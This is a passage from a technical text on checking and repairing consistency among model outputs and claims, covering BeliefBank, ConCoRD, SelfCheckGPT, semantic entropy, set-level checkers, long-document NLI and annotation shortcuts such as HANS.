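*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of repair to yes-or-no answers about 85 animals and plants from Macaw, a question-answering model. Macaw answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but also to many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", so only about 54% of its yes answers were correct.

Kassner and colleagues took the 2,612 constraints from ConceptNet and WordNet, two public databases of everyday and lexical knowledge, rather than from an NLI model. Some were implications (if something is a dog, it has a tail), which they checked by hand, and others were exclusions (nothing is both a bird and a fish). When Macaw's answers included both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate, the solver rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

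Another method, feedback, puts three earlier answers into the prompt for a new question. The question-answering model Macaw answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but changed its answer to no when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| With the solver and feedback | 86.6 | 97.0% |

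Consistency here is the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfy. It was bound to rise, since the solver minimises violations of those same constraints. F1 is better evidence, though it probably overstates the improvement too, because Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the facts by hand and derived the other labels from the constraints.

The solver also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak constraints linked such properties to cats, and together they outweighed the strong constraint against a rat being a feline. This is the same effect as in the museum example.

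### ConCoRD

Collecting constraints by hand is impractical for open-ended text. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, had an NLI model supply them instead. Their system, ConCoRD, works as follows:

1. A base model produces one or more candidate answers to each question, with probabilities.
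2. A small language model turns each question and answer into a statement.
3. An NLI model labels pairs of statements, and the system discards labels whose probability is below a threshold $\lambda$.
4. A MaxSAT solver chooses the answers. A parameter $\beta$ sets how much the base model's confidence counts against the NLI model's labels.

In their example, the base model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The NLI model labels the two statements a contradiction, so the solver switches the second answer to Kabul. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since their wording allows one city to be the capital of two countries. The repair works because NLI models use the looser standard of contradiction.

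ConCoRD multiplies scores, whereas the formula above adds them. A kept statement with probability $p$ contributes a factor of $p/(1-p)$, and a violated relation with probability $p$ contributes a factor of $1-p$. In the museum example, keeping Daily and Monday gives $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, while keeping only Closed gives 9. ConCoRD would keep Closed and reject the other two, the opposite of the earlier result. So the decision can depend on how the builder turns confidences into weights, even when every NLI score is right.

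Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank questions with two sizes of Macaw. The F1 scores were:

| Base model | Alone | With ConCoRD | With the hand-collected constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.905 |

Surprisingly, the NLI constraints did better than the hand-collected ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the weak ones may work better than rigidly applying fixed rules. The sentences also suit an NLI model unusually well because they are short, explicit and about familiar things.

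The gains were smaller on questions about images, where ConCoRD chose between a model's top two answers. It raised LXMERT's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and ViLT's from 78.4% to 80.4%. Always picking the right answer when it was among the two would have given 82.4% and 88.2%, so ConCoRD achieved about 30% and 20% of the possible improvement.

No NLI model worked best in every test. On BeliefBank, a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI scored 0.931 and an ALBERT model trained on the same data scored 0.892, but ALBERT did slightly better on questions from web searches. Whether entailments or contradictions were more useful also varied. With Macaw-Large, using only entailments gave 0.827, slightly worse than no repair, while using only contradictions gave 0.892. With Macaw-3B, entailments were more useful.

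A recent descendant, *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026), uses MaxSAT to choose the missing premise of an incomplete argument. It scores each candidate by taking the weight of the NLI links that must be violated to make the conclusion true, as a share of the total weight, and subtracting the share of the conclusion's parts that the premises entail. The candidate with the lower score is chosen. In one example, the correct candidate scores $385/442 - 1/7 \approx 0.73$ and the wrong one scores 1. But four of the correct candidate's five links are contradictions, with weights from 91 to 98, and its only entailment has a weight of 57. It is chosen because the other candidate's links are all contradictions.

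### Contradictions between sampled answers

If a language model knows a fact, it should give much the same answer each time someone asks, whereas invented details tend to vary. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales use this to look for false sentences without consulting any outside source. They generate a passage, sample $N$ more passages from the same prompt, and check each sentence of the original against every sample. In the NLI version, the sample is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. The score for sentence $i$ is

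$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{z_C}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_C}}$$

where $z_E$ and $z_C$ are the entailment and contradiction logits for sample $n$.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences contained false information. They drew 20 samples for each passage. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve and the correlation with human ratings of whole passages. Random scores would give an area equal to the share of sentences in the target class.

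| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| Rarest word across the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompted ChatGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

NLI performed nearly as well as the prompted model with much less computation. Counting words also worked fairly well, so part of the signal comes from words that rarely appear in the other samples.

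The formula leaves out the neutral logit, which matters when a sentence adds a detail that none of the samples mention. Suppose the classifier gives such a sentence 0.96 for neutral, 0.03 for contradiction and 0.01 for entailment. Its score is $0.03/0.04 = 0.75$, which looks like a clear contradiction but comes from the ratio of two tiny probabilities. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting invented content, uses the ordinary contradiction probability instead, so its version would score the sentence at 0.03. That version would usually miss an invented detail that appears only once. *OpenHalDet* also scores a whole response by its worst sentence, so a long response has more chances to get a high score by mistake.

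Neither version can detect an error that the language model repeats in every sample. Manakul and colleagues also compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. When they used NLI for this comparison, the score for finding accurate sentences rose from 66.1 to 71.6 and the correlation for passages rose from 0.74 to 0.79, although a single paragraph covers only some of the facts.

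### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy also starts from repeated samples, but it uses entailment where SelfCheckGPT uses contradiction. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wanted to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answer without counting differences in wording. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, add up the probabilities within each group, and compute the entropy over groups:

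$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c), \qquad p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s)$$

Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of France, and it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three separate answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects that the model is fairly sure of the answer. If the NLI classifier failed to match "Paris" with "It's Paris", the entropy would return to 0.94.

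The classifier reads each answer together with the question, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own. Kuhn and colleagues checked its grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given text. The answers were short, which makes it relatively easy to tell whether two mean the same thing.

Requiring entailment in both directions separates answers that differ only in their level of detail. "In May 1993" entails "in 1993", but "in 1993" does not entail "in May 1993", so they count as two meanings, just as "in 1993" and "in 1987" do. The method also compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, assuming that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A classifier's judgements may not follow this rule, even though real equivalence does, and the groups can then depend on the order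 of the answers.

Later methods are designed to avoid the NLI step. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small predictor to estimate semantic entropy from the language model's internal activations. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent their meaning. This needs no classifier, but sentences such as "the museum is open on Mondays" and "the museum is closed on Mondays" often have similar embeddings. The method may therefore group contradictory answers together.

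### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Suppose a set contains these statements:

- Everyone who signed has paid.
- Ann signed.
- Ann has not paid.

The statements "Everyone who signed has paid", "Ann signed" and "Ann has not paid" cannot all be true, but any two can be true if the third is false. A perfect NLI classifier would therefore find no contradiction in any pair, and a MaxSAT solver given only pairwise constraints would keep all three statements without violating any constraint. MaxSAT can handle a constraint on three statements, but an NLI model that reads one pair at a time cannot supply one.

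Checking triples can still miss conflicts, because a conflict may involve more than three statements. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for any $N \ge 3$ there is a set of $N(N-1)/2$ statements that is inconsistent although every pair in it is consistent. For example, suppose an office has three time slots for four meetings, and six statements say, one for each pair of meetings, that the two are at different times. The six statements cannot all be true, because at least two meetings must share a slot. But any five can be true, because the two meetings in the omitted statement can share a slot, so checking five statements at a time would find no conflict.

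### Checking a whole set

The obvious alternative is for a model to read the whole set at once. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, trained a small encoder, RoBERTa-base, to do this. Their system, SC-Energy, joins all the statements into one input and returns a single number, the energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. For a consistent set $S_C$ and an inconsistent set $S_I$, the training loss is

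$$L = \max\left(0,\; E(S_C) - E(S_I) + \alpha\right)$$

so training pushes the two energies apart until they differ by at least $\alpha$.

They tested it on two datasets. In Set-LConVQA, a set of questions and answers about images, every inconsistent set contains a pair that conflicts directly, such as one answer that a desk is brown and another that it is pink. In Set-SNLI, which they built from SNLI sentences with logical templates, some conflicts arise only when three statements are taken together. The table gives macro F1.

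| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| SC-Energy, trained on both datasets | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| SC-Energy, trained only on the other dataset | 0.508 | 0.432 |

GPT-4o performed much better when it was given the whole set. SC-Energy performed better still, but the last row suggests that it had learned dataset-specific patterns more than consistency in general. When the version trained on Set-LConVQA was fine-tuned on 200 Set-SNLI examples, its score on Set-SNLI rose from 0.432 to 0.727. All the statements also have to fit within the encoder's input limit.

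A verdict on the whole set does not say which statements to remove. He and colleagues address this with QXR, which repeatedly asks a language model whether a group of statements is consistent:

1. The system asks about the full set and stops if the answer is "consistent".
2. Otherwise, it narrows the set down to a minimal conflict, a group that becomes consistent if any one member is removed. It splits the statements in half and shrinks one half while keeping the other as context, because a conflict like the one about Ann may have members in both halves.
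3. It deletes a statement from the conflict and starts again.

QXR needs far fewer questions than checking every combination of statements. Thirty statements form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If the language model always answers correctly, the number of questions needed to find a conflict of $k$ statements among $N$ grows only in proportion to $k \log N$. However, each question contains many statements, so it takes more computation than scoring a pair.

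He et al. compared QXR with a single prompt asking for the largest consistent subset. The single prompt often deleted too many statements. On sets built from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the single prompt kept 61.7% of the statements it should have kept, compared with 95.7% with QXR. But on sets built from FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the single prompt, with an F1 of 0.989 compared with 0.964 for QXR.

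The VitaminC results provide little evidence about joint inconsistency, because every conflict in those sets is between two statements. He et al. also did not run a pairwise NLI baseline. Their scoring accepts any smallest repair, so deleting the true statement in a contradictory pair counts as a success. They suggest giving statements different deletion penalties, which would reintroduce confidence weights, and they warn that automatic deletion can suppress valid minority evidence.

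Another option is to translate the statements into formal logic and run a theorem prover, which can handle conflicts among any number of statements. However, translation errors can make the premises contradictory, and any statement can be proved from contradictory premises. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), which uses a prover for NLI, a repair step changed 378 labels, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52 cases, the translated premises contradicted one another, so the prover could derive the hypothesis and labelled it true. On the ProverQA dataset, leaving labels unchanged in such cases would have made 96.4% of the remaining changes correct, but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points, because some of the blocked changes had been right by luck.

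### Why most alarms can be false

GPT-4o's poor result on Set-LConVQA when it checked pair by pair needs a different explanation, because every conflict in that dataset appears in at least one pair. Song and colleagues report that pairwise checking tends to label too many sets inconsistent. A set is labeled inconsistent if even one pair is wrongly judged contradictory, and larger sets have more pairs to misjudge.

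Suppose a set has 40 statements, which make $40 \times 39 / 2 = 780$ pairs, and 10 of these are real contradictions. The classifier finds 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then raises $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ correct alarms and $0.02 \times 770 = 15.4$ false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 15.4} \approx 37\%$$

On a test set of 780 pairs, a third of them contradictions, a classifier with these error rates would raise about 244 alarms, of which 234, or about 96%, would be real. The share is lower for the 40 statements only because contradictions are rarer among them. For 90% of the alarms there to be real, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13%.

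Larger sets usually make this worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements. With 80 statements and 20 real contradictions, only about 22% of the alarms would be real. Even in a consistent set of 10 statements, which has 45 pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^{45} \approx 60\%$ if errors are independent.

The damage depends on the repair rule. The simplest rule deletes every statement involved in an alarm. If the roughly 24 alarms in the 40-statement example fell at random, they would involve about 70% of the statements, so this rule would delete around 28. MaxSAT would delete fewer, because removing one statement can resolve several alarms, but it would still delete good statements to satisfy false constraints.

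Comparing each statement only with its five most similar neighbours would cut the 780 pairs to at most 200. If those included all 10 contradictions, about 70% of the flagged pairs would be real contradictions at the same error rates. That figure is probably optimistic, because a classifier is most likely to mistake compatible statements for contradictions when they are similar.

Checking the flagged pairs with a second model is likely to help more, and it requires only about 24 further judgements. If the second model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 real contradictions and 0.3 false alarms would remain, so 96% of the remaining flags would be correct. The actual figure would be lower because two models trained on similar data will share some mistakes. The second check also can't recover a contradiction that the first one missed.

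## What goes wrong on long text

Most of the pairs discussed so far consist of one or two short sentences, while posts, contracts and news articles are much longer. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) show in *SummaC* how a classifier can fail on such text. They took a news text and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no basis in the text. With the whole text as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis, a strong NLI classifier gave entailment a probability of 0.91. When they paired each sentence of the text with each sentence of the summary, the entailment probability for the last summary sentence was never above 0.04.

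### Why long pairs are hard

Classifiers are trained mostly on short premises. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average premise has 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) in SNLI, 28 in MultiNLI and 80 in ANLI. In ContractNLI, a dataset of statements to check against legal contracts, it has 2,409. Many encoders accept at most 512 tokens, and the usual default is to cut off the rest, which in an argument may well include the conclusion.

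Below that limit, a long premise hurts performance less than one might expect. Schuster and colleagues trained one classifier on five sentence-level datasets and tested it on the long pairs from Yin, Radev and Xiong's *DocNLI* (2021). With hypotheses of up to 20 tokens, its scores stayed high for premises much longer than those in its training data, then dropped sharply near the input limit. Long hypotheses were a bigger problem, and Schuster and colleagues suspect this is because they tend to make several claims. The premise has to establish all of them, and a classifier trained on photo captions has had few training examples that require checking each claim.

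Evidence may also be spread over several sentences, so that a claim follows only when they are read together. A sentence such as "He refused" means little without the earlier sentence that identifies him and what he refused.

### Scoring every pair of sentences

SummaC splits both texts. If the document has $M$ sentences and the summary has $N$, the classifier computes an entailment probability $E_{ij}$ for each document sentence $i$ and summary sentence $j$. The simplest version takes the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results:

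$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

In the news example, the three maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence it would be 0.985.

Averaging can hide a false claim in a long text. If nine summary sentences score 0.985 and a tenth scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. Taking the minimum avoids this but lets one misjudged sentence decide the result. Laban and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 72.1% with the average and 68.8% with the minimum. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing gives 50%. Schuster and colleagues, who used a different classifier and an extra scoring step, found the minimum slightly better.

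Laban and colleagues compared SummaC's 72.1% with 61.3% for a classifier that read the whole document at once. The two methods used different classifiers, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. A further experiment does, by varying the split while keeping the classifier fixed:

| Document split into | Summary split into | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC |
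| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Nothing | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two-sentence blocks | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentences | Nothing | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting both texts raised the first classifier's accuracy by 14 points and left the second's unchanged. The second did best when only the summary was split. The benefit of splitting therefore depends heavily on the classifier, and anyone choosing one should test it on unsplit text first. The combination in the last row is best avoided because a single document sentence can rarely support a whole summary.

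The maximum uses only one document sentence for each summary sentence. SummaC's second version uses the whole distribution of scores. It sorts the entailment scores for summary sentence $j$ into 50 equal bins, counts the number $n_{bj}$ in each bin $b$, and learns a weight $w_b$ for each bin:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{b=1}^{50} w_b\, n_{bj}$$

Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 artificially altered summaries, and accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.4%. However, they also used labelled examples to choose a decision threshold for each dataset. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small fact-checking model, tested both versions on ten datasets. The learned version scored 71.3% with tuned thresholds but 62.1% with a fixed one, while the simple version fell only from 70.4% to 67.9%. The simple version is therefore the better choice for someone building a graph without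 labelled examples.

### What the maximum rule costs

False alarms add up over the sentences of a document as they do over a set of statements. Suppose a claim is compatible with all 100 sentences of a document, and the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction for 1% of such pairs. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false contradiction is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

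If a model wrongly labels 1% of sentence-claim pairs as contradictions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false contradiction between a claim and a 10-sentence document is about 10%. With a fixed threshold, long documents will therefore seem to contradict more claims than short ones. Keeping the chance at 5% for 100 sentences would require an error rate of about 0.05% per pair.

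The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all 100 pairs share the same hypothesis and neighbouring sentences share a topic. Dependence leaves the expected number of false contradictions at one, but usually makes them cluster. If the sentences fall into ten groups of ten, and the classifier errs either on a whole group or on none of it, the chance of any false alarm drops to $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%$. Each false alarm then consists of ten flagged sentences, which a user could easily mistake for strong evidence. If all 100 errors always occurred together, the chance would be 1%. (In theory errors could also avoid one another, which would push the chance above 63%, but there is no obvious reason why a classifier's errors would do that.)

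The degree of dependence is hard to guess, so it is safer to run the complete procedure on documents of several lengths that are known to be consistent, and set the threshold based on the false alarms it produces.

### Retrieving evidence first

A retrieval step reduces the number of comparisons. The system in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) finds the five sentences most relevant to a scientific claim and scores each one separately with an NLI classifier. With five independent pairs and a 1% error rate per pair, the chance of at least one false contradiction would be only about 5%. The real rate is probably higher, because retrieval tends to select sentences similar to the claim, and false contradictions are most likely between similar sentences.

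Similarity is also an imperfect way to find evidence, because a sentence can closely resemble a claim but be neutral towards it. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a sentence announcing a later discussion of whether the claim is true. They therefore rank sentences by their entailment and contradiction scores. On ContractNLI, the top-ranked sentence was part of the annotated evidence 61% of the time, compared with under 1% for a randomly chosen sentence. The method still scores every sentence, so it saves no computation.

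Their simplest decision rule takes the highest score for each label over all $n$ sentences,

$$\bar{p}_E = \max_{1 \le i \le n} p_{E,i}, \qquad \bar{p}_C = \max_{1 \le i \le n} p_{C,i}$$

and chooses whichever of entailment and contradiction has the higher maximum, provided that it exceeds 0.5. Otherwise the answer is neutral. On DocNLI pairs with a short hypothesis and a premise of over 512 tokens, this raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.41.

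A second rule, reranking, joins the $K$ sentences with the highest entailment scores and the $K$ with the highest contradiction scores into a short text. The classifier scores the hypothesis against this text twice, once with each group first, and the results are averaged. On ContractNLI, reranking with $K = 5$ raised the average F1 for entailment and contradiction from 0.415 to 0.528. F1 for contradiction alone rose from 0.257 to 0.404, perhaps because the classifier could compare sentences wrongly flagged as contradictions with the evidence for entailment, but it is still too low to rely on for attack edges.

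*LegalWiz* (2025) adds checks for contradictions in legal documents that take more computation and human effort. After a first filter, an NLI model labels the remaining pairs. A language model then examines the pairs labelled as contradictions and any others where the NLI model's confidence is 0.7 or less. People verify the results.

### Breaking the hypothesis into claims

Even a single sentence can make several claims. A common remedy is to have a language model break it into atomic claims $a_1, \dots, a_K$, each stating one fact, and to accept the sentence only if the document supports all of them. With the maximum rule for evidence, the score is

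$$S = \min_k \max_i E(d_i, a_k)$$

where $E(d_i, a_k)$ is the probability that passage $d_i$ entails claim $a_k$. The tests in *MiniCheck* suggest that this helps less than one would expect:

| Checker | Sentence kept whole | Split into atomic claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| AlignScore, an earlier fact-checking model | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| SummaC, simple version | 67.9% | 69.1% |
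| SummaC, learned version | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | 73.3% |

One likely reason is that errors accumulate when a sentence is split into claims that are checked separately. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, it will reject about 19% of sentences that make four supported claims, assuming independent errors. Splitting also multiplies the number of checks by two to four. Checking each atomic claim in a biography of 110 to 150 words against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. However, splitting does show which part of a sentence lacks support.

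*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) reduces computation by using a language model only once per response, to extract the claims. An NLI classifier then compares each claim with every chunk of the source document.

Splitting makes the problem of pronouns worse, so some systems first rewrite each sentence to stand alone. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes this step, decontextualisation, as learning a model $P(S_d \mid S_a, C)$, where $S_a$ is the original sentence, $C$ its context and $S_d$ the rewritten sentence. "He refused" might become "The minister refused to sign the treaty". In *MiniCheck*'s tests, GPT-4 rewrote 11% to 57% of the claims in each of seven datasets, but no checker's average accuracy improved. The paper's explanation is that the claims and documents were already about the same subject, so the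 checkers could guess what the pronouns meant. A system that compares every pair of posts in a debate can't assume that both posts are about the same subject.

### Training on longer pairs

Another approach is to train the classifier on long texts. Yin and colleagues assembled 942,314 training pairs from three collections of news summaries, a question-answering dataset and ANLI. They used real summaries as hypotheses that the articles entail, and created hypotheses that the articles do not entail by replacing words, names or a whole sentence in a summary. They checked 200 of these altered summaries by hand and found that none was true of its article.

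RoBERTa-large reached an F1 of 61.2 on the test set, where random guessing gives 19.9, and did worse as hypotheses got longer. Longformer, an encoder designed for long inputs, scored only 44.4, even with inputs of up to about 1,300 tokens. But Yin and colleagues only had enough memory to use its smaller version, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer inputs help.

Training on DocNLI transferred well to other tasks. On two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories, a classifier trained on DocNLI scored 90.0% and 85.8%, compared with 75.4% and 70.7% for one trained on MultiNLI.

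MiniCheck's training data targets evidence spread over several sentences. One of its two procedures works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 breaks a claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains the content of all these sentences.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents that each leave out one sentence, which normally makes the claim unsupported.

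The other procedure removes sentences from real articles and has a language model work out which claims still follow. The two procedures together produced 14,000 examples. Adding these to 21,000 ANLI pairs raised the accuracy of a model with 770 million parameters from 59.9% to 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Much of this gain comes from scores that better suit a fixed threshold. With tuned thresholds, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 75.1%. Judging the 13,000 test examples cost \$0.24 with MiniCheck and \$107 with GPT-4.

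Both datasets merge neutral and contradiction into one label, as Cabrio and Villata's original two-way system did, so a model trained on them can predict support edges but not attack edges.

### Contradictions within one document

A document can also contradict itself, and the two sentences may be pages apart. For *ContraDoc* (2023), Li, Raheja and Kumar had a language model pick statements from documents and write contradictions of them. They either added each contradiction to the document or replaced the original statement with it, and had people check the results. GPT-4 did best of the models they tested and could outperform humans, but it was unreliable on contradictions that depended on nuance and context.

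Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on the same data in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. The data has 449 inconsistent and 442 consistent documents, with an average length of about 37 sentences.

| Method | Inconsistent documents found | Consistent documents flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt | 76.3% | 39.9% | 68.0% |
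| Majority vote over several answers | 78.7% | 29.7% | 74.4% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 67.0% | 14.4% | 76.5% |

Flagging 40% of consistent documents is a poor result, but it would be hard for a sentence-pair classifier to match. A 37-sentence document has 666 sentence pairs, so if errors are independent, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.08% per pair to stay under 40%.

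GPT-4o was worse at locating the inconsistency. With one prompt, it quoted the inconsistent sentence in only 53.6% of the inconsistent documents. Tan and colleagues also joined documents in pairs to get texts with two inconsistent sentences. With majority voting, GPT-4o recognised 87.8% of these as inconsistent but quoted both sentences in only 4.6%. On the original documents, removing the quoted sentences and asking again raised the share where GPT-4o found the inconsistent sentence to 63.4%, though it then quoted about six sentences per document. GPT-4o is well behind current models, which may do considerably better.

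When large models check claims against a text, length alone seems to reduce their accuracy only slightly. In *LC-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o's sentence-level accuracy on English claims was 82.9% with contexts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 79.9% with contexts of 64,000 to 128,000. The accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.1% to 56.9%.

### What splitting does to an argument

Most of these tests use news, encyclopedia articles or answers to factual questions, where a sentence usually means the same on its own as in context. Sentences in arguments often change meaning when taken out of context, so splitting may not have the same benefits there.

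Concessions can be misread when they are separated from their context. *MiniCheck* gives an example from a radio discussion in which one speaker says that airlines will blame delays on weather and labour problems beyond their control. The other replies that he understands about the weather, but that labour problems are the airlines' own responsibility. A summary claims that experts disagree with the airlines on both. A checker has to read the reply together with the remark it answers to see that the summary is wrong about the weather. A similar problem arises when a debater writes "Calls do calm some drivers, but the danger outweighs this". The first half alone supports the opposing side, so a builder who splits the post may draw a support edge from that half to the argument the post was meant to defeat.

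Writers also quote opponents to answer them. Suppose one sentence of a post reports that phone companies consider hands-free calls safe, and the next cites tests showing that they are not. When a model scores the post against the claim that hands-free calls are safe, the first sentence may get a high entailment score and the second a high contradiction score. The method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* takes the maximum entailment score and the maximum contradiction score independently, so both can be high for the same claim. A builder should treat two high scores as a sign that the post discusses the claim, and have a model read the whole passage before drawing an edge.

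A conditional loses its meaning if a program separates its parts. "If the ban covers hands-free calls, delivery firms will go bankrupt" doesn't assert that the ban covers such calls or that any firm will go bankrupt. A careless split into atomic claims turns both parts into assertions, and an opponent's reply that the ban exempts hands-free calls would then seem to contradict the post.

In all these cases, it seems better to split the hypothesis and keep the premise in paragraphs. SummaC's results suggest that, with a suitable classifier, this lowers the score only slightly. With a classifier trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC, the learned version of SummaC scored 74.3% when the premise was kept in paragraphs and 74.4% when it was split into sentences.

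Conclusions that need several premises are harder to score, because the premises may be in different paragraphs or posts. The maximum rule scores each premise separately and finds no support, just as pairwise checks miss the conflict over Ann's payment. Giving all the premises to a language model at once can cause the opposite error, where the model finds support even though a premise is missing. *InteGround* (2025) found that, for claims needing several pieces of evidence, language models often answered "entailment" when a necessary piece was missing, apparently filling the gap from their own knowledge. NLI classifiers were more conservative. Adding the classifier's verdict to the language model's prompt helped it detect missing evidence, but also made it reject more claims whose evidence was complete.

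## Shortcuts and adversarial text

A classifier can often find the right label without comparing the two texts. One premise in the Stanford corpus (SNLI) is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Negation is so common in SNLI's contradictions that the word "not" alone predicts the label well. A surface feature that predicts the label this way is a shortcut. Shortcuts are hard to notice on test pairs from the same source, because they work there too. They can fail on other text, and a writer who knows about them can exploit them.

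### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces these shortcuts to the quick methods workers used to write hypotheses. Workers removed detail to write entailments ("There are at least three people on a loading dock"), added a purpose to write neutral sentences ("to help provide for her family"), and often negated something to write contradictions. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since "animal" and "outdoors", which both appear in the sample entailment, are among the five words most closely tied to the entailment label. Length also helps predict the label, and half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral.

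Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with 34% to 35% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and did better than always choosing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where workers wrote the hypotheses themselves.

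A hypothesis-only result shows that a shortcut is available, but a classifier that reads both texts might not use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones. DIIN, a strong model in 2018, scored 87.6% on MultiNLI's easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Some of this gap may arise because the hard pairs are also difficult for other reasons. The gap has since shrunk. With a similar split, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, scored 93.6% on easy pairs and 87.4% on hard ones.

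In an argument graph, a hypothesis-only shortcut affects every edge that points at the same argument. Suppose the word "never" in a claim adds 0.1 to its contradiction score with each of the 39 other arguments in a debate. If the scores serve as weights, the shortcut adds 3.9 to the total attack on the claim, about as much as five real counterpoints would add at the average score that Misra and colleagues measured on iDebate.

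### Word overlap and syntax

Another shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to detect this and two narrower versions of it. The 30,000 pairs come from templates, and every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Half of the pairs are entailments. The others look like these:

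| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the words appear in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| The words appear there in an unbroken run | The judges heard the actors resigned. | The judges heard the actors. |
| The words form a complete clause there | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

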